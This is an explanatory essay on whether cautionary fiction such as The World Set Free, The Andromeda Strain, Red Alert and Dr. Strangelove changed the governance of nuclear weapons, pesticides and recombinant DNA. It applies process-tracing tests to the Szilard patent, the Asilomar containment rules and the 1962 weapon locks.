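# Has cautionary fiction ever changed how a dangerous technology was governed?

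## How to tell whether a story changed a rule

Cautionary fiction consists of invented stories that show a technology causing harm, whether or not their authors meant to change policy. Examples include Mary Shelley's novel *Frankenstein* (1818) and *The Day After*, a 1983 American television film about a nuclear war and its survivors in Kansas. Journalists, scholars and politicians have often credited such works with changing governance, meaning the laws, treaties, directives, agency rules and professional codes that regulate how people may use a technology.

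A rule can follow a story without being caused by it. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty abolishing a class of nuclear missiles four years after *The Day After*. Biologists halted some of their own experiments on genes five years after Michael Crichton's novel *The Andromeda Strain* (1969), in which a microbe from space kills almost everyone in an Arizona town. The timing suggests a connection, but plenty of other things happened in those years. James Mahoney, in *Sociological Methods and Research*, separates three things that a researcher has to establish: that an initial event took place, that an outcome took place, and that the event caused the outcome. The dates of a film and a treaty are easy to look up, so nearly all the difficulty lies in showing that one led to the other.

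Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962) is nonfiction, a documented argument against the careless use of pesticides that opens with an invented chapter about a town where the birds have died. It belongs in the comparison because people often cite it as proof that a book can change the law, and because Carson, like any novelist, had to reach regulators through her readers. But she gave readers evidence as well as a fable, so any influence the book had cannot be credited to the fable alone.

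### The technologies and the rules

The nuclear arms race began in earnest when the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the United States dropped two on Japan. The world's stock of warheads peaked at more than 70,000 in the mid-1980s, according to L'Orient Today's *Monitor sees concerning rise in deployed nuclear weapons* (2026). SIPRI (2026), a Stockholm institute that tracks armaments, put the stock at about 12,187 in January 2026. The last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026 without a replacement (Exchange Monitor, *Morning Briefing*, 2026).

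Chemists first made the synthetic insecticide DDT in 1874, but nobody discovered that it killed insects until 1939, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in its *DDT Regulatory History* (1975). The United States produced it in bulk during the Second World War to control typhus and malaria. Farmers took it up after 1945 because it was cheap and kept working long after spraying, but that persistence also let it build up in animals' bodies. In June 1972 the agency's head, William Ruckelshaus, cancelled nearly all remaining US registrations of DDT, with exceptions for public health, quarantine, a few minor crops and exports, according to EPA's *DDT Ban Takes Effect* (1972).

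In the early 1970s, scientists first made recombinant DNA by joining genetic material from different organisms. They hoped to use it to make new medicines, including human insulin, but some feared that a common gut bacterium carrying a gene from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and spread among people.

The table lists the best-known claims linking stories to rules, including some about computers and weapons. Listing a claim means only that people have made it.

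| Story | Date | Rule or process that people link to it | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Frankenstein* (novel) | 1818 | Recombinant DNA ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts | 1977 |
| *Red Alert* (novel) | 1958 | Emergency hotline between Washington and Moscow | 1963 |
| *Silent Spring* (non-fiction with an opening fable) | 1962 | US cancellation of most uses of DDT | 1972 |
| *The Andromeda Strain* (novel) | 1969 | Scientists' pause on some recombinant DNA work; US federal guidelines | 1974; 1976 |
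| *WarGames* (film) | 1983 | US presidential directive on computer security | 1984 |
| *The Day After* (television film) | 1983 | US–Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles | 1987 |
| *The Terminator* (film) | 1984 | United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, which attack targets without a human decision on each attack | from 2014 |
| *The Cobra Event* (novel) | 1997 | US presidential directives on terrorism, including biological attack | 1998 |

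The gaps between story and rule run from about a year to 159 years. A short gap makes a connection easier to imagine, but officials may already have been working on the rule when the story appeared. Over a longer gap, more of the other events in between may have influenced the rule.

### Four tests

Political scientists call the close study of evidence within a single case process tracing. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, sorts that evidence by how much it can prove. Failing a hoop test eliminates a hypothesis, while passing only keeps it possible. Passing a smoking-gun test confirms a hypothesis, while failing only weakens it somewhat. Collier warns against applying these categories rigidly, since the same evidence can count for more or less depending on the exact claim. This matters for stories because "it changed the law" may mean that a film started a law, hastened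 it or altered one clause.

The timing test asks whether officials had begun to prepare the rule before the story appeared. If they had, the story did not start the process, though it may still have sped it up or changed the resulting rule. If they had not, the story could have started the process, but the timing alone does not prove that it did. The date of the first petition, draft or hearing is a better guide than the date of the finished rule, because rules take years to make. The DDT order of June 1972, for example, closed roughly three years of administrative inquiry (Ruckelshaus, 1972, *Consolidated DDT Hearings*).

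The next thing to look for is a document trace, a record made at the time, such as a diary, memo, transcript or legal text, that links the story to the decision. An official who writes on the day "I have changed my position because of this film" has left very strong evidence of influence. Most traces are much weaker, showing only that a decision-maker saw the film, liked it, or said years afterwards that it had mattered. In the symposium *Popular Culture Matters* (Sabaratnam, Hudson and colleagues, 2019), the foreign policy scholar Valerie Hudson takes the example of President Ronald Reagan, who enjoyed Tom Clancy's thrillers. His enjoyment of the novels falls far short of showing that they influenced his administration's foreign policy. Hudson doubts that even public admissions of influence are enough, because any one person knows so many stories. A missing document is only mild evidence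 against a story's influence, since few officials write down what they watched the night before.

To apply the counterfactual test, a researcher asks what would probably have happened if the story had never appeared. Anyone who claims that a story caused a rule assumes an answer, usually without stating it, and Fearon (1991), in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, urges researchers to make theirs explicit and defensible. Fearon explains the problem using degrees of freedom, which equal the number of cases minus the number of possible causes under study, minus one. A single rule and a single story give 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, and nobody can legitimately infer a cause when the result is negative, so the researcher has to add cases. The researcher can imagine the same case without the story, but may imagine whatever suits the argument. Another option is to find real cases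 that are similar except that the story is absent, though they may also differ in some way that nobody has noticed.

An imagined case is more believable when it makes a small change, such as a broadcaster pulling a film from the schedule, than when it makes a large one, such as nobody fearing nuclear war. It should also trace the effects only a short way ahead, and allow for campaigners who wanted the rule anyway and would have rallied around something else. Most importantly, it has to consider the other events and pressures that could explain the same rule. In a 2019 addendum to the article, Collier credits the political scientist Sherry Zaks with showing that rival explanations can also coexist or overlap. For instance, an accident may get the public's attention, and people may then learn from a film what to fear.

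The last test is persistence, which is whether the rule survived and whether it reduced the danger that the story showed. This test measures how much the story's influence mattered. It doesn't show whether the story caused the rule, because a story may bring about a rule that the next government repeals.

### An invented example

Suppose that in March a national broadcaster shows a film in which a train carrying chlorine derails in the capital and the gas kills thousands. In November of the following year, the transport ministry bars chlorine trains from city centres, and newspapers credit the film.

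The ministry's files contain a draft regulation from January, two months before the film was broadcast, so the film did not start work on the regulation. But that draft covers only labels on tank cars. The clause about city centres first appears in May, so the film may still have prompted that clause.

The minister says in memoirs published twenty years later that the film was decisive, but this is weak evidence because she had heard the story told many times by then. Her diary is better evidence. In her entry for the night of the broadcast, she wrote that she had watched the film, slept badly and wanted to know why the trains ran past parliament. The next morning she sent her staff a memo asking for a clause on routes. Together, the diary and memo are close to conclusive evidence for the narrow claim.

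In April, however, a real chlorine train derailed abroad and killed eleven people, which could well have prompted the clause instead. A neighbouring country had the same railway company and the same news of the accident, but not the film, and it adopted a similar clause nine months after the ministry did. The ministry would probably have acted without the film, but later. Within three years, officials had exempted most shippers from the clause, and chlorine was passing through the capital again at night.

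The film had a real effect, but a much smaller one than the newspapers reported. It brought one clause forward by some months, and that clause then weakened.

### Salience, opinion and decision

A story can raise an issue's salience (how much people think about it), change opinions about what should be done, or change a decision. Much of the exaggeration about stories comes from confusing these effects. Evidence for one is often presented as evidence for another, and audience figures are most often misused this way.

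Research on the news has long distinguished an issue's salience from people's opinions about it. McCombs and Shaw (1972), in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*, started from the political scientist Bernard Cohen's remark that the press often fails to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about". Iyengar, Peters and Kinder (1982) later supported the idea with experiments in *Experimental Demonstrations of the “Not-So-Minimal” Consequences of Television News Programs*, which found that television news strongly affects which problems viewers consider important. It is less certain that this applies to fiction, because news returns to a subject night after night and viewers take it to be true, while a television film may be broadcast only once.

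Lurid imagery does not always change public opinion. In Good Authority, the political scientists Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young describe a survey experiment on autonomous weapons with a representative sample of 1,000 Americans. Calling the weapons "killer robots" did not make people more opposed to them, and neither did asking first about science fiction films, except among people who had seen a great many of them. These heavy viewers were also more hostile to the weapons in general, but the films may not be the reason, since people choose what they watch.

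A story can change a decision without moving public opinion if it influences a president or a senior scientist. The decision can also stay the same even if millions of people worry, so each effect needs its own evidence. To measure salience, researchers can use surveys of which problems people think are important. To measure opinion, they can use polls of what people want done, ideally taken before and after the story appeared. To find out whether the story affected a decision, they can look in the papers of whoever made it.

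### Causes and shared images

Fiction may also matter in a looser way, by supplying the images people use to argue about a decision even if it doesn't change the decision. In Duck of Minerva's *Friday Nerd Blegging* (2013), Carpenter describes how the international relations scholars Iver Neumann and Daniel Nexon classify such effects. Fiction may inform, by giving people diffuse knowledge that they bring to politics. It may enable, by lending a policy the force of a metaphor, or naturalise, by making a political idea feel familiar before anyone proposes it. In the strongest version, it determines, because decision-makers who know nothing about a subject rely on what they have seen on screen.

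A causal claim has the form "X led to Y", while a claim about shared images has the form "in this setting, people understand Y as X". A diplomat who pictures the Terminator on hearing "autonomous weapon" has taken a meaning from the film, but may still vote exactly as instructed. Carpenter finds the scheme useful but hard to apply. If officials adopt a policy because of what they learned from a film, that looks like ordinary causation, and Carpenter cannot say how a researcher would tell an enabling effect from a naturalising one. *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (Carpenter 2016) later explored these questions through interviews with campaigners.

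The argument is most plausible in cases like early American space policy, where officials had no history of conflict in space to draw on. Slaughter (2024), in *The Wrath of Khong*, argues that science fiction gave them a common vocabulary and a shared picture of machines that did not yet exist, and that the idea of space as a frontier shaped what they wanted, whether or not they read science fiction themselves. Little of this policy was written down, so Slaughter infers some of it from programmes and budgets, which makes the link to particular stories hard to check. The argument also depends on officials knowing the same images. Hudson recalls that in 2003 the Pentagon had to hold a special showing of *The Battle of Algiers*, a film about the Algerian war of independence, because so few officers knew it.

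Counting references to a story also doesn't show which side the story helped. Orthia (2019), who studies science in popular culture, notes that in the 1990s debates over research on human embryos, scientists and politicians who favoured the research were more likely than their opponents to bring up *Frankenstein* or *Brave New World*, to reassure people about what they were not doing. Orthia also argues that citizens who cite a novel did not necessarily get their opinion from it. The novel may just be a convenient way to voice a worry that real accidents had already caused. The counterfactual test is hardest to apply here, because a speaker without Shelley's monster could have cited Faust or the sorcerer's apprentice. Showing that the image mattered would require evidence that the argument would have gone differently with another one.

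## Stories read by scientists: Szilard's atomic bomb and the gene-splicing pause

A story can affect governance before any politician has heard of it if it reaches the scientists building the technology. Scientists decide which results to publish and which experiments to put off, and governments have sometimes turned those decisions into official rules. The physicist Leo Szilard read H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free* (1914) about a year before he conceived of a nuclear chain reaction, and later said the novel was why he kept the idea secret. The biochemist Paul Berg, who led the 1974 pause on some recombinant DNA experiments, had read *The Andromeda Strain* but resented reporters connecting the novel with his work.

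### Wells's atomic bombs

In Wells's novel, a scientist named Holsten first deliberately breaks up atoms in 1933, using a speck of bismuth (the technology blog The Technium reproduces the passage). Industry adopts atomic power, and in a world war in the 1950s, airmen drop atomic bombs by hand. *Between science and science fiction* (Korenič Tratnik, 2026) quotes Wells's description of the bombs, which contain lumps of an invented element, Carolinum. The lumps go on exploding for weeks, losing half their power every seventeen days and scattering radioactive matter over the ground. After the bombs have destroyed the world's major cities, the survivors hold a conference at Brissago and set up a world government.

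Wells took the science from the chemist Frederick Soddy and dedicated the novel to him. A physicist of the 1930s could therefore have found much of the same speculation about atomic energy in Soddy's *Interpretation of Radium* (1909), which did not include the novel's war.

Szilard already knew Wells's politics. *Moonshine* (Rhodes, 1986) recounts that in 1928 Szilard read *The Open Conspiracy*, a tract in which Wells called on scientifically minded industrialists and financiers to establish a world republic. The following year he travelled to London to meet Wells and bid for the Central European rights to his books.

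Szilard (1968) says in *Reminiscences* that he read the novel in Berlin in 1932. It made a great impression on him, but he took it as fiction and did not ask whether such things could happen. His widow and a co-editor transcribed this account from tapes made around 1960. The Nuclear Museum states that the novel "triggered a fascination with atomic energy", which is more than Szilard claimed.

In September 1933 Szilard, who had left Germany that spring, read a newspaper report that Ernest Rutherford, Britain's leading nuclear physicist, had dismissed the idea of getting industrial power from atoms as "moonshine". By his account, Szilard was thinking about this as he crossed a London street when he saw how Rutherford might be wrong. The neutron, which James Chadwick had discovered the year before, carries no electric charge, so an atomic nucleus does not repel it. If an atom of some element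 released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, those two could release four, and those four eight. After eighty doublings there would be more than 10²⁴ neutrons, about as many as there are atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. A lump of the element would also have to exceed a certain mass, now called the critical mass, or too many neutrons would escape through its surface.

### The secret patent

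Szilard filed his first patent application on 12 March 1934, without knowing of any element that behaved in this way. On The Nuclear Secrecy Blog, the historian Alex Wellerstein concludes that the resulting patent describes neither a bomb nor, really, a reactor. One of its schemes passes a reaction back and forth between carbon and beryllium. A carbon nucleus absorbs a pair of neutrons stuck together, a particle for which Szilard had no good evidence, and emits one ordinary neutron. A beryllium nucleus absorbs that neutron and emits a new pair, which can start the next round. Because each round starts and ends with a single pair, the reaction can continue but cannot grow into an explosion. The patent also considers reactions that multiply, but names no substance that would sustain one. Szilard had mentioned uranium and thorium as candidates in an early draft, but he removed that passage.

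Szilard assigned his chain-reaction patent to the British Admiralty because an inventor could legally keep a patent secret only by giving it to the government. He knew what a chain reaction would mean, he recalled, "because I had read H. G. Wells". If he remembered correctly, reading a novel led him to keep a discovery secret five years before any other physicist saw a reason to.

However, Szilard's recollection from around 1960 is weak evidence. By then Hiroshima had been bombed and he had told the story before, and at least one error suggests he remembered it as neater than it was. He said Wells had correctly dated the discovery of artificial radioactivity to 1933, but Irène and Frédéric Joliot-Curie announced it in January 1934. In a 1957 letter he also gave a plainer reason for the secrecy, that a chain reaction might "set up violent explosions", and the passage his editors print from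 it does not mention Wells.

Szilard's correspondence with the General Electric Company (1934), a British firm, is better evidence from the time. On 17 March 1934, five days after his first filing, he sent the company's head, Sir Hugo Hirst, some pages of Wells's novel to read on holiday. He recommended the opening of the chapter on the new source of energy and called the other parts "rather boring". He wrote that it was all moonshine, of course, but he thought the writers might predict the industrial uses of recent physics better than the scientists.

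The letter shows that Szilard connected the novel with his own idea within days of filing. It doesn't confirm that the novel made him afraid of bombs, since he chose pages about energy to interest an industrialist. His silence about weapons proves little either way, because someone seeking commercial backing had good reason to leave them out. His later word is the only direct evidence linking Wells to the secrecy.

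In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (Grace, 2014), Wellerstein suggests that Szilard had a further motive for making the patent secret. Secrecy would force military and technical officials to look at it closely, and Szilard hoped they would then pay for experiments. Szilard could have had both motives. The officials kept the patent secret but did not fund the work. Wellerstein thinks they were right to be unimpressed, because the scheme depended on a nuclear reaction that nobody had observed.

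### From fission to the bomb project

Szilard spent the next few years testing elements and failing to raise money. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent because he could not make the process work. A few weeks later he learned that Otto Hahn, in Berlin, had found that uranium undergoes fission, splitting in two when it absorbs a neutron. Szilard saw at once that the fragments might release more neutrons. Everything Wells had predicted, he recalled, "appeared suddenly real to me". He cancelled the withdrawal of the patent.

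The novel had not been enough to keep the idea alive, and it took a laboratory result to revive it. But Szilard had been thinking about chain reactions for five years, and in Wellerstein's view no one was better prepared to see what fission could mean.

He now tried to persuade other physicists not to publish. Enrico Fermi's first response was "Nuts!" Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at about 10 per cent, and their colleague Isidor Rabi replied that 10 per cent is not remote "if it means that we may die of it". In February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, asking that any such results stay private among American, British and French physicists. Joliot-Curie published anyway in March, and the New York group followed in April.

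The campaign failed in the short run, but Wellerstein considers it Szilard's most important contribution. It led physicists to set up their first serious system for reviewing papers on security grounds, which the American government gradually absorbed into military secrecy between 1939 and 1943. If Wells contributed to Szilard's instinct for secrecy, he played a small, indirect part in a lasting form of governance.

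The case for crediting Wells with the bomb project itself is much weaker. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt, drafted by Szilard, warning that uranium might make bombs possible. Roosevelt appointed a committee, which first promised $2,000 for graphite. According to Szilard, nobody in the United States ran an experiment on a chain reaction in natural uranium between the end of June 1939 and the spring of 1940. This slow start counts against the familiar view, repeated by Korenič Tratnik, that the letter set in motion the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the bomb.

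Wellerstein doubts that the bomb would have come any later without the letter. Other parts of the government were already looking into fission. The push to build a bomb came in 1941, when British scientists convinced Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, that the United States could build one without great difficulty. The bomb-making programme did not begin until late 1942. The dates support his view, since the programme began three years after the letter and followed a separate British study.

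Fear of Germany also explains Szilard's actions far better than fiction does. By 1939 he had fled Hitler, expected a war, and feared that Germany would build the atomic bomb first. His friend Eugene Wigner, also a refugee, had proposed alerting the American government months before the Einstein letter, and nothing in Szilard's account suggests that Wigner got the idea from a novel.

Szilard's reading did not bring about what Wells wanted either. Wells had used the bombs to argue for a world government, whereas Szilard saw the danger as a reason for secrecy and for helping the Allies build the bomb first. In July 1945 he organised a petition asking President Harry Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless Japan had first refused publicly stated terms. Seventy people signed the final version, but it never reached Truman. After the war Bush and many other scientists favoured international control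 of atomic energy, and in September 1945 Bush warned Truman that the alternative was a secret arms race. The American government gave up on international control as relations with the Soviet Union worsened.

### Tumour viruses and the gene-splicing pause

Biologists left a fuller record of how they came to stop some of their own experiments in 1974. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) reconstructs the events in detail. Donald Fredrickson was not a neutral observer, because he ran the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) when it issued its gene-splicing rules, but he draws on letters, reports and recordings from the time.

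Berg's laboratory at Stanford was working with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Berg wanted to use the virus to carry bacterial genes into animal cells, and his student Janet Mertz planned to put the combined DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In June 1971 Mertz described the plan on a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Robert Pollack, who taught the course, telephoned Berg because he feared that the altered bacteria would escape and spread.

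The worry had a factual basis. SV40 could make human cells in a dish look cancerous, and it had already reached millions of people through contaminated polio vaccine. Pollack compared the situation to a real disaster, speaking of a "pre-Hiroshima condition". In the Science History Institute's podcast *Science, Interrupted* (2025), Berg recalls being outraged at first. After consulting friends and colleagues, he decided that he might accept the risk for himself but had no right to accept it for others. He put off the experiment that autumn.

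In January 1973 about 100 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to discuss tumour viruses. They found no proof that any known virus caused cancer in humans, and no sign of unusual cancer rates among people who had received the contaminated vaccine. But by then gene splicing was becoming much easier. Mertz and others had found that an enzyme called EcoRI cut DNA so that the loose ends stuck to any other DNA cut the same way. Mertz now needed two enzymes instead of six, and she thought a bright high school student might manage it.

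At a conference in New Hampshire in June 1973, Herbert Boyer described using the enzyme EcoRI to join two plasmids, small rings of bacterial DNA, each carrying resistance to a different antibiotic. Someone called out that scientists could now combine any DNA. The attendees voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and the two chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, made the request in a letter that *Science* printed in September. They warned of hybrid plasmids or viruses "with biological activity of unpredictable nature".

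The academy turned to Berg, who gathered a small group in April 1974. That July, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* appeared in *Science*, signed by Berg, Baltimore, Zinder and eight others. Historians usually call it the Berg letter. It asked scientists everywhere to join a voluntary moratorium on two kinds of experiment. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The second would join DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself inside a cell. The letter also asked scientists to think carefully before adding animal DNA to bacteria, and called for NIH guidelines and an international meeting.

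### Asilomar and the rules on containment

About 150 molecular biologists met at Asilomar in February 1975, with sixteen journalists watching. They had to set precautions for hazards that nobody had measured, and the experiments that would measure them were among those on hold. They decided to match the precautions to the guessed level of danger.

Physical containment used equipment and procedures to keep organisms inside the laboratory. At the meeting, the British biologist Sydney Brenner promoted biological containment, which meant working with bacteria, viruses and plasmids too weak to survive outside the laboratory if a mistake or a broken filter let them escape.

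The participants quarrelled over the categories, and James Watson, who had signed the Berg letter, now wanted to end the moratorium without such detailed restrictions. On the third evening, a panel of lawyers told the scientists how they might face lawsuits and outside regulation. According to Fredrickson, this made them more determined to reach an agreement themselves. The next morning they voted to resume work under safeguards, and only four or five people opposed the final statement. A day later, an NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories.

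The full NIH guidelines followed in 1976. They banned some experiments and assigned others minimum levels of physical and biological containment. Physical containment ran from P1, an ordinary laboratory with good working habits, to P4, where researchers worked behind airlocks with organisms in sealed cabinets. Biological containment ran from EK1, the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli*, K-12, to EK3. EK2 required that no more than one bacterium in 100 million be able to maintain the foreign DNA outside special laboratory conditions. EK3 required further proof from tests in animals or people.

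The level also depended on where the DNA came from. Random fragments of mouse DNA required P3 and EK2. Fragments from monkeys or humans required P4 and EK2, or P3 and EK3, because they were more likely to contain viruses that could infect people. The committee had little data on which to base these judgments about relative danger.

### What *The Andromeda Strain* added

Crichton's novel appeared before Pollack's telephone call, so by the timing test it could have influenced the biologists. In an interview, Science History Institute's *The Andromeda Strain* (2025), the historian Luis Campos describes finding references to the novel throughout their correspondence and minutes. A 1974 editorial in the journal *BioScience* was headlined "Andromeda Strain" and warned of "appalling dangers to the human race". Campos argues that scientists used the story to imagine what might go wrong, and began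 to denounce it only when journalists took it up.

This is good evidence that scientists shared the image, but it doesn't show that the image started the pause. In the interview, Campos gives only one dated example from before the 1975 conference, the *BioScience* editorial, and it came three years after Berg put off his experiment. The requests of 1973 and 1974 also have little in common with Crichton's plot, in which a space microbe kills within moments and later eats through the seals of an underground laboratory. The Berg letter dealt with antibiotic resistance, toxins and tumour viruses, which scientists already knew about.

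Berg said that he had read the book and seen the film but could not think of a way to create anything similar. He said his methods moved genes around and did not create new ones. He also complained that reporters had missed the point, since he supported the research and only wanted to do it safely. Berg had an obvious interest in distancing himself from a horror story, so his denials are not decisive. But they fit the sequence of events, and nobody has produced a diary or letter in which a leader of the pause credits Crichton.

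The counterfactual supports the same conclusion. Without the novel, Pollack would still have known about the hamster tumours and the contaminated vaccine, and the people designing containment could still have learned from Fort Detrick, the army's centre for dangerous microbes, and from the quarantine of returning astronauts. Writers also had other monsters to draw on. Stanley Cohen, one of the inventors of gene splicing, opens his explanation of the technique in *The Manipulation of Genes* with the Sphinx, the Minotaur and the Chimera.

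The novel probably had more effect on public attention. Few people outside biology knew what a plasmid was, and Campos thinks the story gave them some sense of why laboratory safety might concern them. People often cited it as the debate moved to the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, and to bills in Congress. At NIH, someone the minutes do not name complained that talk of the Andromeda strain was "molecular politics, not molecular biology".

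*The Andromeda Strain* may also have made institutions more cautious than the evidence warranted. In a 1976 memo, Stanford's licensing office suggested using patent licences to discourage research that might unleash "an Andromeda strain", and warned that the university could share the blame if it seemed to be profiting. The memo directly links the novel to one university's concerns about reputation and licensing, but not to the NIH guidelines. Laboratory designers called the tendency to overcomplicate research buildings "Andromeda Strain Design Syndrome". The name does not prove that the novel made any particular laboratory more elaborate, since fear of lawsuits could have had the same effect.

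### Davis's complaint and the loosening of the rules

By 1977 some biologists thought that such scenarios were doing damage. Bernard Davis, a microbiologist at Harvard Medical School, said in Time's *Doomsday* that people who warned of an Andromeda strain were "either hysterics" or trying to wreck a new field of research. He offered to drink recombinant DNA. Davis argued that the critics did not know how long laboratories had handled dangerous germs safely, or how hard it is for a microbe to become dangerous. To cause an epidemic, a microbe has to survive in the body, overcome its defences and pass to other people, and a single added gene is unlikely to provide all three abilities. The gene may even slow the microbe's growth, so that ordinary bacteria outcompete it.

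Time pointed out that the scientists who most strongly supported the research had thought most about these scenarios, and that their own caution had first brought the dangers to public attention. Pollack, Berg and Singer had raised the alarm, so Davis could hardly blame it all on novelists or hostile outsiders. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff objected on different grounds, asking whether a few scientists had the right to interfere irreversibly with the results of millions of years of evolution, a question that drinking a flask of bacteria would not have answered. The Harvard Crimson's essay *Darwin, Pasteur and the Andromeda Strain*, published that February, likewise distinguished between the immediate risk that new organisms would cause harm and the more conjectural risk of interfering with evolution.

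The evidence on the immediate risk increasingly supported Davis. At a conference in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977, specialists concluded that there was no serious risk of K-12 being turned into an epidemic germ. The strain could not establish itself in a normal human gut. Researchers also found that bacteria carrying added DNA usually lost out to their unmodified relatives, and that some supposedly novel combinations could arise in nature. Laboratories in several countries had completed more than 250 investigations without any sign of harm. That record alone could have been the result of good containment, but the studies showing that the bacteria survived poorly were direct evidence that the danger was smaller than people had feared.

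NIH did not substantially relax the Asilomar restrictions until the end of 1978, almost four years after the meeting. Campos adds that the mood was changing too. In 1980 the Supreme Court allowed a patent on a living microorganism, and companies were hoping to use altered bacteria to make insulin and growth hormone. Commercial promise may have made people more willing to accept the reassuring evidence, although the main findings came first. According to the jacket of Davis's *Storm Over Biology* (1986), history had amply supported his efforts against the "hysteria". That is fair for the K-12 lab strain, but it doesn't show that the scientists were wrong to pause before they had the data.

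The rules loosened but did not disappear. The NIH committee that first met the day after Asilomar held its forty-second meeting in February 1990, where it considered a proposed experiment to put a recombinant gene into cancer patients.

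## Novels and films about accidental nuclear war, 1957 to 1964

Szilard and Berg could act on their own worries, by keeping a patent secret or putting off an experiment. By the late 1950s governments controlled nuclear weapons, so a novelist who feared the weapons had to reach officials or voters. *On the Beach*, *Red Alert*, *Fail-Safe* and *Dr. Strangelove* are reputed to have done so. People link them to three measures of 1962 and 1963: an order to put coded locks on some American nuclear weapons, the hotline between Washington and Moscow, and the Limited Test Ban Treaty, under which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up all but underground nuclear tests.

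### What goes wrong in each story

Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach* (1957) is set in Australia, where the survivors of a nuclear war wait for its radioactivity to reach them. Shute explains only briefly how the war began, and the nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling summarised that explanation in an essay on accidental war, *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960). Albania bombs Naples, an unknown attacker bombs Tel Aviv, and after Egypt bombs Washington the Americans retaliate against Russia, apparently by mistake. Schelling thought this might be a caricature, but that it captured what most people meant by accidental war. Real fallout had already harmed people far from a test site, though on a far smaller scale than Shute imagined.

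Peter George, a Royal Air Force officer, published *Red Alert* in 1958 under the name Peter Bryant. In the novel, a general in Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran America's nuclear bombers, believes that war with Russia is inevitable and sends his bombers to attack so that his country will have to strike first. In *Fail-Safe* (1962), by Eugene Burdick and Harvey Wheeler, a technical fault sends bombers towards Moscow. Wheeler had tried out the idea in a short story, "Abraham '59". Its narrator is an interpreter sitting with the president beneath the White House when they learn that a squadron has gone astray (Nanz, *Das Rote Telefon*, 2014). George sued over *Fail-Safe*'s resemblance to *Red Alert* and settled out of court.

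Stanley Kubrick based *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) on *Red Alert* but turned it into a comedy. In the film, an insane general orders an attack that sets off a Soviet doomsday machine nobody can switch off.

The Air Force denied that the events in these novels and films could happen. *Dr. Strangelove* opens with a notice stating the Air Force's position that its safeguards would prevent them. According to *The Air Force versus Hollywood* (Burr, 2010), the Air Force also made a documentary, *SAC Command Post*, to refute the novels and films.

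On the main point, however, the storytellers were closer to the truth. The journalist Eric Schlosser reported in *Almost Everything in “Dr. Strangelove” Was True* (*The New Yorker*, 2014) that President Dwight Eisenhower had reluctantly allowed about half a dozen senior commanders to use nuclear weapons without contacting the White House if their forces were under attack and time was short. In early 1964, while *Dr. Strangelove* was in cinemas, nothing prevented an American bomber or missile crew from using its weapons against the Soviet Union. Lindley (2009), in *What I learned since I stopped worrying and studied the movie*, considers the doomsday machine unrealistic but thinks almost everything else in the film might have happened. But Eisenhower's permission covered only forces under attack, whereas the fictional generals start the war themselves.

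### Which came first

| Date | Story | Rule or other event |
|---|---|---|
| 1954 | | Fallout from an American test sickens Japanese fishermen |
| 1957 | *On the Beach* (novel) | Activists found a national campaign against testing |
| 1958 | *Red Alert* (novel) | Early proposals for a hotline |
| December 1959 | *On the Beach* (film) | Eisenhower's cabinet discusses the film |
| April 1962 | | United States formally proposes a hotline |
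| June 1962 | | President John F. Kennedy orders locks for weapons in NATO |
| October 1962 | *Fail-Safe* (novel) | Cuban missile crisis |
| June 1963 | | Hotline agreement |
| September 1963 | | Senate approves the test ban treaty |
| January 1964 | *Dr. Strangelove* (film) | |
| October 1964 | *Fail-Safe* (film) | |

The two films of 1964 came too late to cause any of the three measures. The novel *Fail-Safe* appeared after the order for locks and the first formal hotline proposal, so it could at most have hastened the hotline agreement or the test ban. Only *On the Beach* and *Red Alert* came early enough to have influenced all three.

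### Locks for the weapons in Europe

The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962) contains Kennedy's order of 6 June 1962 and the memo that persuaded him. The order required locks on all American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, for use by either American or allied forces. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, explained that longer-range missiles and most bombs would get an electromechanical lock that kept the weapon from working until someone entered a preset number. Bombs that could not easily take this device would get a mechanical combination lock over the socket for an arming plug. The programme would cost about $23 million and take until August 1964.

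Wiesner listed four possible aims for such locks. They might stop an "individual psychotic", satisfy the legal and political requirements of American control, prevent unauthorised use by American or allied troops in a crisis, or make a stolen weapon useless. The first aim sounds like *Red Alert*, but Wiesner wrote that existing safeguards already met it at least in part. He could also have got the idea without reading a novel. In 1960 Schelling had attributed warnings about a "mischievous psychotic" in an air force partly to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and his colleagues. Experts were studying the danger too. The *Document Library* on the website The President and the Bomb lists an October 1958 report on accidental or unauthorised detonation that Fred Iklé wrote for RAND, a research institute close to the Air Force. *Red Alert* came out the same year.

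The other three aims had more to do with conditions in Europe. The United States kept roughly three thousand nuclear weapons there, few of them locked, and little prevented allied officers from using them without American approval, according to Schlosser. At one German airfield, a visitor asked an American sentry what he would do if a pilot tried to take off without permission. The sentry said he would shoot the pilot, and the weapons scientist Harold Agnew told him to shoot the bomb instead. Kennedy stopped sending weapons to the allies after reading a congressional committee's report on the problem. The halt lasted until plans for the locks were under way, according to the National Security Archive.

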